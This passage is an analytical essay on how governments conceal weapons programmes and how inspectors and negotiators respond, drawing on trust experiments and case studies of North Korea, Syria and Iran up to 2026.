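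The advantage of denial seems to extend from individuals to organisations. Fuoli and colleagues note that experiments on trust between individuals have consistently found that denial works better than apology after breaches of integrity. Their paper, *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (2017), reports the same result for a company accused of corruption. ASU News' *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (2021) describes a study that coded real companies' responses to crises and compared them with media coverage over the next seven days. One of the researchers explains that an apology can make matters worse because it admits guilt.

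These results are a poor guide for a government facing inspectors. The students were judging a stranger they could not investigate, so they were more like newspaper readers than inspectors. A denial may protect a government's reputation with the public, as the survey experiments on accused states also suggest. But a government that denies having something cannot show it to inspectors, who may need to see it to confirm that the programme has ended.

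### Confessing to part of it

Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi (2014), in *I cheated, but only a little*, studied people who had cheated and could then confess to all of it, some of it or none. Partial confessions were common, especially among those who had cheated as much as they could. People correctly expected a partial confession to be more believable than no confession, but they did not foresee how they would feel. Those who confessed in part felt worse afterwards than those who confessed fully or not at all.

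The finding about belief helps to explain why a government might admit only part of what it hid. After Iraq's partial admission about biological weapons in July 1995, the Security Council began to discuss easing sanctions, but Hussein Kamel's defection exposed much of the rest within weeks. An experiment that measures how believable a partial confession is when people first hear it can show why confessing in part is tempting, but not the harm it does if the rest comes out later.

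Feeling bad about a half-truth probably matters less in government. An official who drafts an incomplete declaration can tell himself that he is following orders or protecting his country, and the leader who gave the order may never have to defend it face to face.

A party under enough pressure may also confess to something it did not do. *The “partial innocence” effect* (Cardenas, Sanchez and Kassin, 2025) examines false guilty pleas involving behaviour that was partly unethical. An accuser that offers relief only in return for a confession should therefore check whether the confession is true.

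### Starting hard or starting soft

Experiments on the order of moves give some support to starting with a tough position, which makes a later cooperative offer look more generous. In a 1993 study of the good-cop, bad-cop tactic, Hilty and Carnevale found that bargainers conceded more to an opponent who started tough and became cooperative than to one who did the reverse.

Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested Osgood's GRIT in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and found that announcing conciliatory moves and then carrying them out increased cooperation. This is consistent with Hilty and Carnevale's findings, because GRIT is meant for a conflict already under way, and in both lines of research one side softens after a period of hostility.

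Neither experiment was designed to test what to do after discovering concealment. Toughness in a bargaining experiment usually means demanding more money, and a player can safely wait for a better offer. A government's tough opening may involve sanctions or moving troops, which can convince the other side that it will be punished whatever it does. A bargaining game without a threat of punishment cannot reproduce this problem, which Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. The experiments do suggest that an accuser who opens with a firm demand can still gain cooperation by softening later.

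### From students to governments

The stakes in these experiments are much smaller than in disarmament talks, but it is unclear whether this makes the results overstate or understate how governments would react. A student can punish a liar at a cost of $7.50. A government that walks out of a disarmament agreement may have to pay for new weapons and live with a greater risk of war, so it has much more reason to overlook a lie. But it also has more reason to punish one, because a lie about weapons threatens it far more than a lie about $47 threatens a student.

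The experimenters also made guilt much clearer than it usually is between states. Boles and colleagues told responders the true totals, and the accountant's students read an official ruling. Intelligence services offer judgements that may be wrong and that the accused can dispute. A government that is only 70% sure of a violation should punish less readily than a responder who has seen the figures. It may also keep suspecting an innocent party, which a responder who had been told the truth could not do.

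The effect of memory is harder to judge because the participants had just met. Schweitzer and colleagues expected betrayal to do more harm in an established relationship. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which admitting an offence restored cooperation better than denying it after a short interaction, but worse after a longer one. They still expected their own results to hold in longer relationships. Governments keep records, so an old deception can shape the judgement of officials who were not there at the time. American analysts, for instance, remembered that their predecessors had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme.

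A government is also made up of many people, while the liar in most of these experiments was a single person. Inspectors who overlook this may mistake disobedience by individuals, such as the Iraqis who buried centrifuge designs in their gardens, for a broken promise by the state. A government can also blame one official for a deliberate policy, as Iraq tried to do with Kamel, and inspectors may wrongly believe it.

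After a change of leader, the person who promises to stop lying may not be the person who lied. Experiments with a single fixed partner cannot test how this affects trust. F. W. de Klerk had served in the governments that hid South Africa's bombs, but he could present their dismantling as part of a wider break with the past. The IAEA still checked his account against the uranium records, much as Schweitzer's participants waited to see whether their partner kept returning the $9.

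## Can a deal go ahead while the account of the past is incomplete?

South Africa had already dismantled its bombs when the IAEA began checking its records. North Korea in 1994 and Syria in 2013 still had working programmes, so negotiators had to choose what to deal with first. Both times they started with the present danger, which was plutonium in North Korea and nerve agents in Syria, and left the gaps in each country's account of its past activities for later.

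### How samples contradicted North Korea's declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. The following month it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than the several kilograms a bomb takes. It said it did this in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon.

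Inspectors wiped cloths over equipment in the reprocessing plant and sent them to laboratories. Plutonium from a reactor includes the isotope plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing strips out the americium, so whatever a laboratory finds later has built up since. If we ignore the americium's own slow decay, its ratio to the remaining plutonium-241 after t years is

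e^(0.0485t) − 1

That comes to about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The laboratories found traces of at least three ages, which pointed to reprocessing in 1989, 1990 and 1991. A single operation would have left traces of only one age. The mix of isotopes in the plutonium also differed from the mix in the waste it had supposedly come from, so North Korea had to have more plutonium, more waste or both.

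The samples showed when North Korea had separated plutonium, but not how much. American intelligence thought the country might have enough for one or two bombs. The waste could have revealed the amount, and American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. North Korea had covered one of them with earth and planted trees on it.

In February 1993 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, demanded special inspections of both sites. A safeguards agreement allows these when the agency decides that a state's own information and routine visits are not enough. The agency had never demanded one from an unwilling state before. The United States let the agency show the photographs to its Board in a closed session, and the Board backed the demand. North Korea replied that the sites were military and that the agency was acting on an enemy's intelligence. On 12 March North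 Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice.

The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, but still refused the inspections. Blix was right about the chemistry, but he had nothing to offer North Korea in return for an admission that would have shown it had lied.

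### The crisis of 1994

The reactor's fuel was a second record of the past, because fuel changes in composition the longer it stays in a reactor. North Korea claimed that almost all of the roughly 8,000 rods were the original load, but American analysts suspected that the North Koreans had replaced the whole load during a long shutdown in 1989. Inspectors could have tested the claim by measuring selected rods whose positions in the reactor they knew.

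In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the rods quickly, without letting inspectors set any aside. Within weeks Blix told the Security Council that the agency could no longer use the rods to reconstruct the reactor's history. The lost evidence concerned a small past quantity of plutonium. Unloading the rods also put the 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium they contained, enough for perhaps five bombs, within North Korea's reach.

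The United States sought sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. The Pentagon prepared to send reinforcements and studied an air strike on Yongbyon. In mid-June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, agreed to freeze the programme while the two governments talked.

### What the Agreed Framework postponed

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. It set out a long exchange:

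1. North Korea would at once freeze its reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction, with IAEA inspectors watching. It would store the 8,000 rods without reprocessing them. The United States would arrange for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and for two light-water reactors, a type less convenient for making bomb material.
2. When builders had finished a significant part of the light-water project, but before they received the key nuclear components, North Korea would have to satisfy the IAEA that its 1992 declaration was accurate and complete.
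3. The rods would leave the country as the components arrived.
4. North Korea would dismantle the frozen plants by the time the second new reactor was finished.

The Americans and their partners therefore withheld the components, while North Korea did not disclose the answer to the question about its past.

The agreement's weak point was its timing. It set 2003 as a target for the new reactors, but builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. The IAEA expected to need three or four years to check the old declaration, so it wanted to start well before the components were ready, but North Korea did not think it had to allow this. Every delay in construction pushed back the date when North Korea would have to account for its past.

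The agreement did help with one new suspicion. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After negotiations that also involved food aid, American experts visited in 1999 and found empty tunnels unsuited to a reactor. The demand for special inspections in 1993 had not led to such a visit.

### The enrichment accusation and the collapse

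The freeze covered plutonium. The Framework dealt with uranium enrichment only indirectly, by committing North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration in which it and South Korea had renounced enrichment plants.

In October 2002 James Kelly, a senior State Department official, went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. The Americans present understood the North Koreans to confirm it, though North Korea later denied this. The US government made the accusation public within two weeks. In November the consortium supplying the fuel oil decided to stop. North Korea then removed the agency's seals and cameras, expelled its inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It reprocessed the 8,000 rods and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

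Some American officials had wanted the agreement to end. John Bolton, who was an under secretary of state at the time, later wrote in his memoir that the intelligence on enrichment was "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework."

The evidence justified a confrontation but left the size of North Korea's uranium programme unclear. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that the country was building a plant that might produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year by the middle of the decade. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only moderate confidence that the programme still existed.

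### Was the freeze worth it?

Defenders of the Framework, including its chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, compare the plutonium it stopped with the plutonium it left unexplained. The small reactor could make about 6 kilograms a year, or nearly 50 over the eight years of the freeze. The plutonium in the stored rods brings the total to about 75 kilograms. The unexplained amount from before 1992 was probably under 10 kilograms.

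The two larger reactors would have mattered far more. The CIA estimated in 2002 that together they could have made about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for some 45 bombs at 6 kilograms each. That is an upper limit, since North Korea would first have had to finish the reactors and expand its reprocessing. It never finished them, and they decayed during the freeze, so the benefit of halting them outlasted the agreement.

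Some algebra makes the defenders' case more exact. Let M be the plutonium that a freeze keeps out of use and H the amount already hidden. Suppose that insisting on a full account first brings both under control with probability q, and otherwise brings neither. Insisting then leaves (1 − q)(M + H) uncontrolled on average, while freezing first leaves H. The freeze leaves less if

q < M / (M + H)

With M at 75 and H at 10, the negotiators should have insisted on the account before the deal only if they thought insisting had at least an 88% chance of working. After the events of 1993, that estimate would have been very optimistic.

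Critics answer that a freeze gives a government time to build something else. If hidden enrichment raises H to equal M, the threshold falls to 50%. Critics also object that the United States paid North Korea to keep a promise it had already made when it joined the treaty, which might encourage other countries to break theirs.

Defenders reply that Washington was slow to deliver, with the reactors years late and most economic sanctions in place until 2000. These delays may explain some of North Korea's behaviour, but it probably began seeking enrichment technology in the late 1990s, while it was still receiving the oil.

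The freeze seems to have been a good deal for the plutonium it covered. The strongest criticism concerns the US response in 2002 to a programme that was still years from producing a bomb. The United States ended the freeze on plutonium that North Korea could use within months, and had little to replace it with.

### The declaration of 2008 and the centrifuge hall

The Six-Party Talks, with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, gave North Korea a second chance to account for its past. In October 2007 it promised a "complete and correct" declaration by the end of the year. It handed over about 18,000 pages of operating records in May 2008 and the declaration itself in June. Press reports put the declared plutonium at between 30 and 40 kilograms.

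The declaration did not mention uranium enrichment or the help North Korea had given Syria with a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. In a separate confidential paper, North Korea acknowledged only that the United States was concerned about both subjects. American laboratories reportedly found traces of enriched uranium on the operating records.

The United States started to lift sanctions and asked for a verification plan that included sampling. In October it took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, believing that the two sides had an oral understanding on the plan. North Korea then said it had agreed only to site visits, document checks and interviews with technicians. The talks broke down over sampling in December. Sampling had shown that North Korea's 1992 declaration was inaccurate, so North Korea knew what it could reveal. North Korea expelled the remaining monitors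 in April 2009 and tested a second device in May.

In November 2010 North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, a modern hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon. They told him that the hall held 2,000 centrifuges and made fuel for a power reactor. Hecker estimated that it could make up to 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year if they rearranged the machines. Monitors had left the complex 19 months earlier, and he doubted that anyone could have built such a plant in that time without first making and testing centrifuges elsewhere.

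The hall ended the dispute over whether North Korea had been pursuing enrichment, but it could not show how far the work had got by 2002. It also made the undeclared sites a bigger problem than they had been in 1993. The original question about plutonium from before 1992 is still open, but it matters less now that North Korea has made much more.

### Syria's declared stockpile

Syria's deal was much faster. On 21 August 2013 government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, outside Damascus. The attack killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to *US envoy welcomes restoration of Syria's rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Sio, 2026). The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia then helped arrange for Syria to give up its chemical weapons instead. In September Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectorate is the Organisation for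 the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. A joint OPCW-UN mission removed them from the country during a civil war, and Sio dates the destruction of the declared stockpile to August 2014. Inspectors later confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

The OPCW began removing what was on Syria's list before confirming that the list was complete. In 2014 it set up a Declaration Assessment Team to examine the gaps. The team compared Syria's account with samples, documents and interviews, and recorded each serious mismatch as an outstanding issue. By May 2026, 7 of the 26 outstanding issues had been settled, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

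The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of agents and munitions. In a statement made days after the fall of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, the OPCW (2024) said that Syria may never have declared some weapons, and that it had declared others whose fate nobody could verify. Iraq created this second problem for itself by destroying weapons in secret.

### The later attacks and the suspension

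Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons, including sarin at Ltamenah in March 2017 and at Khan Shaykhun the following month, and chlorine at Saraqib in February 2018 and at Douma that April. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* notes that the United States answered the attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma with air strikes. Chlorine has many civilian uses, so a government can get it again after disarming. Because sarin lacks such uses, the 2017 attacks meant that Syria had either kept some of its old materials or made more.

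In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member governments, gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

- declare the facilities where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah;
- declare all the chemical weapons and production facilities it still had;
- resolve every outstanding issue in its first declaration.

Syria did none of them. In April 2021 the full membership suspended some of its rights, including its vote. No member had received such a punishment before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The suspension had little effect. A government that had used sarin after American threats, and had survived two rounds of air strikes, was unlikely to open its files to regain its vote.

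Only the Security Council could have imposed stronger penalties. Its 2013 resolution on Syria threatened measures for non-compliance, but imposing them required another vote, and Russia and China vetoed proposed sanctions in February 2017. Russia has continued to blame the inspectorate. In September 2026 its representative told the Council that the OPCW's staff had politicised the issue for over ten years and dragged it out to put pressure on Syria, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

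### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Russia's complaint became harder to defend once inspectors could look for themselves. Assad fell in December 2024, and the OPCW has been sending teams to Syria since March 2025. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW now has information on more than 100 others, and by May 2026 it had visited over 20 locations.

Some of the first results came from buried barrels, where samples taken in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and further samples the next January contained a second. In May 2026 a team went to several undeclared sites in the north of the coastal region and in central Syria and found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets matched those fired at Ghouta,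 according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

Britain told the Security Council that the discovery proved Assad's government had lied when it said it had no active programme after 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. The bombs prove that the declaration was false, but they could be old stock that Syria withheld in 2013. The sarin attacks are therefore better evidence that the programme was active.

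In June the new government amended the declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, some empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW supervision since 2014. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* points out that these bombs had never been filled, so destroying them removed a means of delivery but no sarin.

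By October Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents and detained 18 suspects, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The following month a team identified equipment that the OPCW thinks Assad's forces used to make or deliver chemical weapons. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told its members about the find on 24 November (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

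The OPCW has again gone ahead without a complete account. The 2021 decision allowed Syria to regain its rights only after it completed all three steps demanded in 2020. In November 2025 the members let the Executive Council decide instead on the basis of "any progress made". The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, although the OPCW had reported in May that Syria had not completed any of the steps.

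This was reasonable because the new government had not hidden the weapons and was helping to find them. Continuing to punish it for Assad's silence would have been perverse. But the OPCW has given up a reward it could have offered if cooperation weakened. Syria is already asking for a timetable for ending the other exceptional measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

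### What happens to evidence and leverage during a delay

The 2013 deal reduced the pressure on Syria without making its programme transparent, as Defence24 concludes. But it also removed some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country where the Islamic State, which itself used sulphur mustard, was about to seize a large area. If negotiators had insisted on a full account first, most of those chemicals would probably have stayed with Assad's army.

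The formula used for North Korea is less helpful for Syria because, under it, every kilogram counts the same. Hidden plutonium from before 1992 could have made at most one or two bombs, and North Korea did not use any. Syria may have kept only a small fraction of its chemical weapons stockpile, but it killed people with what it kept. Postponing the account is riskier when a small remainder is enough for an attack and the government has shown that it will carry one out.

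Delay also affects some kinds of evidence more than others. Reprocessing waste stays radioactive for centuries, so inspectors could still learn a good deal from the sites at Yongbyon if North Korea let them in. Paper and portable equipment are easier to lose. Syria's foreign minister says Assad's government hid or destroyed some of its records. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders near Aleppo disappeared after the OPCW learned of them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Syria also says Israeli strikes have interrupted efforts to find and destroy weapons. A deal that puts off the account can reduce such losses by requiring the declarer to seal sites and preserve records from the first day, as the OPCW has been asking Syria to do since Assad fell.

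The two deals also differed in the leverage they kept. The Agreed Framework withheld reactor components until North Korea gave a full account, although it set no date for this. Syria's deal had no comparable reward, and the threat of air strikes faded as the declared chemicals left the country. Governments also gave up this kind of leverage in 2015, when they closed the IAEA's file on Iran's past weapons work so that a nuclear deal could take effect.

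## What happened each time Iran's account proved incomplete?

The IAEA began investigating Iran's weapons work in 2003. By the time the investigation closed, outsiders had learned of two secret nuclear plants, an undeclared centrifuge design and a third plant inside a mountain. After it closed, they learned of a hidden archive and of uranium at places Iran had never declared. By the end of 2026, inspectors could not verify any of Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

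### Natanz and the declaration of October 2003

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Satellite images showed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a possible heavy-water plant at Arak. Some reactors that produce plutonium need heavy water. Pauly, who interviewed Israeli and American officials, reports that Israel had already discovered Natanz and that Prime Minister Ariel Sharon chose to leak the discovery to the opposition group instead of attacking.

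Early in 2003 Iran admitted to both plants and to a centrifuge workshop in Tehran. Its clearest breaches were older. It had imported uranium in 1991 and later used some of it in secret enrichment tests. Building the plants in secret was a less clear breach, because the reporting rules Iran then followed required it to tell the agency about a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

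The United States wanted the IAEA's Board to report Iran to the Security Council at once. France, Germany and Britain preferred to keep a report in reserve as a threat while they negotiated. The European Union suspended trade talks with Iran in June, and the Board gave Iran until the end of October to explain itself.

In October 2003 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. It also gave the agency a declaration that it presented as a full account of its nuclear activities. The declaration admitted to secret work on enrichment and plutonium but left out the P-2, a more advanced centrifuge than those at Natanz. Iran had obtained the P-2 drawings from A. Q. Khan's network in the mid-1990s. It acknowledged them in January 2004, about three months after the declaration that was supposed to end doubts, when inspectors were also learning from Libya's confession what Khan had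 been selling. Iran said it had done only limited work on the P-2.

Iran also made no mention of nuclear weapons in the declaration. According to Iranian documents that Israel later stole, senior leaders had approved a programme called the AMAD Plan in 1999 or early 2000. They budgeted $100 million for five ten-kiloton warheads and wanted to test a device by 2003. In autumn 2003 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, heard some advisers argue for concessions and others for building a bomb quickly, and chose a middle course. Iran dissolved the AMAD organisation and dropped the test, but continued some research in secret or under civilian cover.

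American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme. Pauly argues that the order to halt the programme was also an order to hide it. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the agencies also thought Iran was keeping open the option of building a bomb.

Pauly admits that this episode counts against his theory. Just after American forces conquered Iraq, Iran made real concessions out of fear, even though Washington had given it no assurance. But Iran still did not give a full account, and most of its concessions were easy to reverse.

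### From the European talks to the Security Council

Iran had reportedly offered the United States a wider bargain in 2003, in a letter that Swiss diplomats passed on. Iran's first request was that Washington stop supporting a change of its political system. If the letter was sincere, Iran felt little assurance that the United States would leave that system alone. Washington did not reply, and it also stayed out of the European talks.

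That absence left the Europeans with little to promise. Iran extended its suspension in November 2004, but President Bush opposed any enrichment in Iran, and the Europeans could not guarantee that he would respect a deal that allowed some. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, recognised that Iran also faced the cheater's dilemma over its past weapons work.

In August 2005 Iran rejected the Europeans' final offer and resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. The following month the Board found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because of breaches the Board had known about since 2003. It had held back the finding to keep the talks going, and did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006.

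By then Iran had restarted enrichment and withdrawn the wider access. The Council demanded another suspension in July and imposed its first sanctions in December. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, predicted privately that Iran would give in, but it kept enriching. The threat of a referral had helped keep Iran's suspension in place for nearly two years, but the referral did not restore it.

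Iranian diplomats complained that the more they cooperated, the harsher the response became. The complaint was partly self-serving, since some of the harshness came from their own omissions. But it would also have looked that way from Tehran, because each new answer led to another question and no sanction had been lifted.

### Fordow

President Obama took office in 2009 offering talks without preconditions. On 21 September, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they had already known about the plant, which was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom.

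The timing suggests that Iran had learned others knew about the plant and wanted to report it before they exposed it. Iran claimed to have met the 180-day rule. The agency answered that Iran had accepted a stricter rule in 2003, which required notice as soon as it decided to build. Iran could not drop that rule on its own, the agency said.

Iran let inspectors visit within weeks, but it got little credit for the letter. A voluntary declaration can show that a government has decided to be open, but if it arrives just before an exposure, the government may only have learned that it was about to be caught.

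Public exposure helped the United States organise other countries to punish Iran. In June 2010 the Security Council passed much stronger sanctions with Russian and Chinese support, and the resolution's wording gave the European Union grounds for an oil embargo in 2012. Iran's crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, and its economy shrank by 9% between 2012 and 2014. But Iran kept Fordow and continued enriching uranium, and serious bargaining began only when a private channel opened.

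### The deals of 2013 and 2015

American and Iranian officials started meeting secretly in Oman in the summer of 2012. Under an interim deal in November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, diluted its 20% material and installed no new centrifuges, in return for access to $7 billion of its frozen money. The full agreement followed in July 2015. Iran agreed to:

- remove two-thirds of its centrifuges;
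- send almost all its enriched uranium abroad;
- enrich to no more than 3.67%;
- redesign the reactor at Arak;
- let inspectors monitor its uranium mills and its nuclear purchases, as well as its main plants.

The other side lifted its nuclear sanctions on Iran but kept those over terrorism, missiles and human rights. Pauly thinks Iran conceded because the United States had made this relief believable. Obama's officials negotiated a law under which Congress could block the deal only with a two-thirds majority in both houses. They also worked to restrain Israel, which had come close to attacking Iran. At one point they sent a different official there every week, because Israel was unlikely to start a war during a visit.

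Iran had other reasons to agree. Sanctions were hurting the country, voters had elected a president who promised relief, and the United States had accepted that Iran could keep some enrichment. Pauly replies that the Oman channel opened a year before that election, and that outsiders had been hinting since 2006 that Iran could keep some enrichment. His second point is weaker than his first because a hint is less than an offer.

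His best evidence is what happened after President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran's oil exports had been just over a million barrels a day when it negotiated the 2015 agreement. They fell to that level again in mid-2018 and below half a million in 2020, yet Iran refused to negotiate and expanded its enrichment. Economic pain alone cannot explain the concessions of 2015. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Trump administration was also asking for far more, with twelve demands that covered much besides the nuclear programme.

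### Closing the file on past weapons work

The agreement could not take effect until the IAEA had dealt with its questions about Iran's weapons research. The agency's fullest report on that research, in November 2011, drew on IAEA inspections and on intelligence from the United States and at least ten other countries. It described work on detonators, explosives and a warhead to fit an Iranian missile.

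Iran had to respond to these questions but did not have to confess. Pauly counts only two admissions: Iran did not deny its well-known dealings with Khan, and it allowed sampling at Parchin, a military site where the agency suspected Iran had tested explosives for a bomb. The suspected test chamber was gone, and the samples contradicted Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals.

In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and continued some of the work until 2009. It found no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The Board then closed the file, although Iran still denied the weapons work.

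American negotiators defended the closure by saying they already knew the answer. Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official at the time, told Pauly that pressing for more would have gained little and might have lost them the deal. He said they might have pressed harder if American intelligence had been poorer.

Pauly was later able to check this claim. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages and 163 discs, which Israel estimated was a fifth of the files there. He compared the documents Israel released with what the IAEA had published before the deal:

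| Subject | What the IAEA had already reported | What the archive added |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation of the AMAD Plan | Its existence, structure and leaders | The budget and the goal of five warheads |
| Detonators, neutron sources and test preparations | The main lines of work | More technical detail |
| Making the uranium core | The name of the project, with almost no description | A nearly finished tunnel complex at Parchin for casting uranium metal |
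| Foreign help | Some assistance and weapon designs | More than a dozen foreign experts and four foreign bomb designs |
| Work after 2003 | Computer modelling until 2009 and purchases until 2007 | How Iran divided the work into open and secret parts |

Israel wanted the deal to fail, so it had good reason to publish the most alarming documents first. Pauly argues that if these contained few surprises, the negotiators must have already known most of what Iran had hidden. That is persuasive for the files Israel released, but it doesn't apply to those it held back or the four-fifths it left in the warehouse. No one has released a record of the Americans showing their evidence to Iran, so Pauly infers that Iran knew how much evidence they had.

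Critics of the closure worried more about checking what Iran did next than about whether it had once wanted a bomb. Without a full account, inspectors had no complete list of the people, equipment and material from the old programme, so they could not tell whether anything was missing. Closing the file also showed Iran that it could outlast the agency's questions.

Pauly's comparison does not settle this argument. It shows that governments knew what kinds of work Iran had done, but they could know that without knowing where the uranium and equipment went. The archive, for example, described weapons research that was mostly familiar, but Iran had kept the designs for 15 years and could have used them again.

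The 2015 deal still looks sensible by the test used for the North Korean freeze. It put almost all of a large uranium stockpile out of Iran's reach, while the unexplained material came from a research programme that had largely stopped twelve years earlier. But the negotiators could have insisted on a full account of the material without requiring Iran to explain its purpose, as inspectors in South Africa had done. Iran stayed silent about the purpose in 2015, and no sanctions relief depended on a complete account of the material.

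### Uranium at undeclared sites

In September 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, publicly said that a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, was a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there the next year and found particles of processed uranium. In 2020 Iran kept inspectors out of two other places, Varamin and Marivan, for months. Samples later taken at both also contained uranium.

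Iran never gave the IAEA an explanation it could accept. In May 2025 the agency reported on these three sites and a fourth, Lavisan-Shian. It concluded that three of the four had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared material. It saw no credible sign that such a programme still existed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* called the findings clear evidence of violations, but said they mostly added detail to what was already known.

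Iran objected that the agency was reopening the file it had closed in 2015. The Arms Control Association disagreed, because closing a file on weapons research did not cancel Iran's duty to account for its uranium. Iran could meet that duty without admitting that it had once tried to build a bomb. Even so, the closure gave Iran this argument, and the unanswered questions sustained suspicion that it was hiding more.

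Iran's incomplete account did not bring down the 2015 deal. Trump had promised during his campaign to abandon it, and Netanyahu presented Iran's nuclear archive only days before Trump withdrew. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal in 2021, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, and American officials said no democracy could give one. Iran had meanwhile begun enriching uranium to 60%.

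### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

By the spring of 2025, Trump was back in office and negotiating with Iran. Western governments wanted the Board to make a formal finding about the uranium traces. The Arms Control Association thought Iran should answer for its violations, but warned that a resolution during the talks could wreck them and lead Iran to cooperate less. The case for going ahead was that Iran had avoided the same questions for six years and another postponement would reward it.

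The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. Iran had just told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States soon joined in. The visit never took place, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Israel bombed Iran the day after the non-compliance finding. Such a finding does not authorise anyone to use force, and the timing alone cannot show that it influenced Israel's decision. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency and has since kept inspectors out of every site that was hit.

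The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran did nothing to carry out the agreement. After the Board passed another resolution on 20 November, Iran formally ended the agreement and blamed the vote. Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) points out that Iranian officials had already declared the agreement void. The vote probably reduced the agency's access very little, though it gave Iran an excuse.

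On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Khamenei. The war lasted until June, when Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum promising to stop fighting and not to threaten each other. They left the details of the nuclear settlement for later and gave themselves 60 days to reach a final deal. Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive some sanctions without permanently ending them, according to WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Within days, an Iranian diplomat said inspectors could visit the nuclear sites only after the final deal.

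The memorandum broke down in less than a month because of a dispute over shipping. WTOP News' *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026) traces the collapse to a clause on the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran read as giving it the right to manage traffic there. Iran attacked ships that used another route, and the United States responded with air strikes and reimposed its blockade and oil sanctions. Relief from the blockade and sanctions had been Iran's main reason to negotiate about its uranium, so the dispute also removed that incentive.

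On 9 September the Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which can veto any new sanctions, cast two of the three votes against. Iran had reason to fear a referral in 2006, but by 2026 it had already suffered two bombing campaigns and the return of the old UN sanctions.

### Uranium that nobody can check

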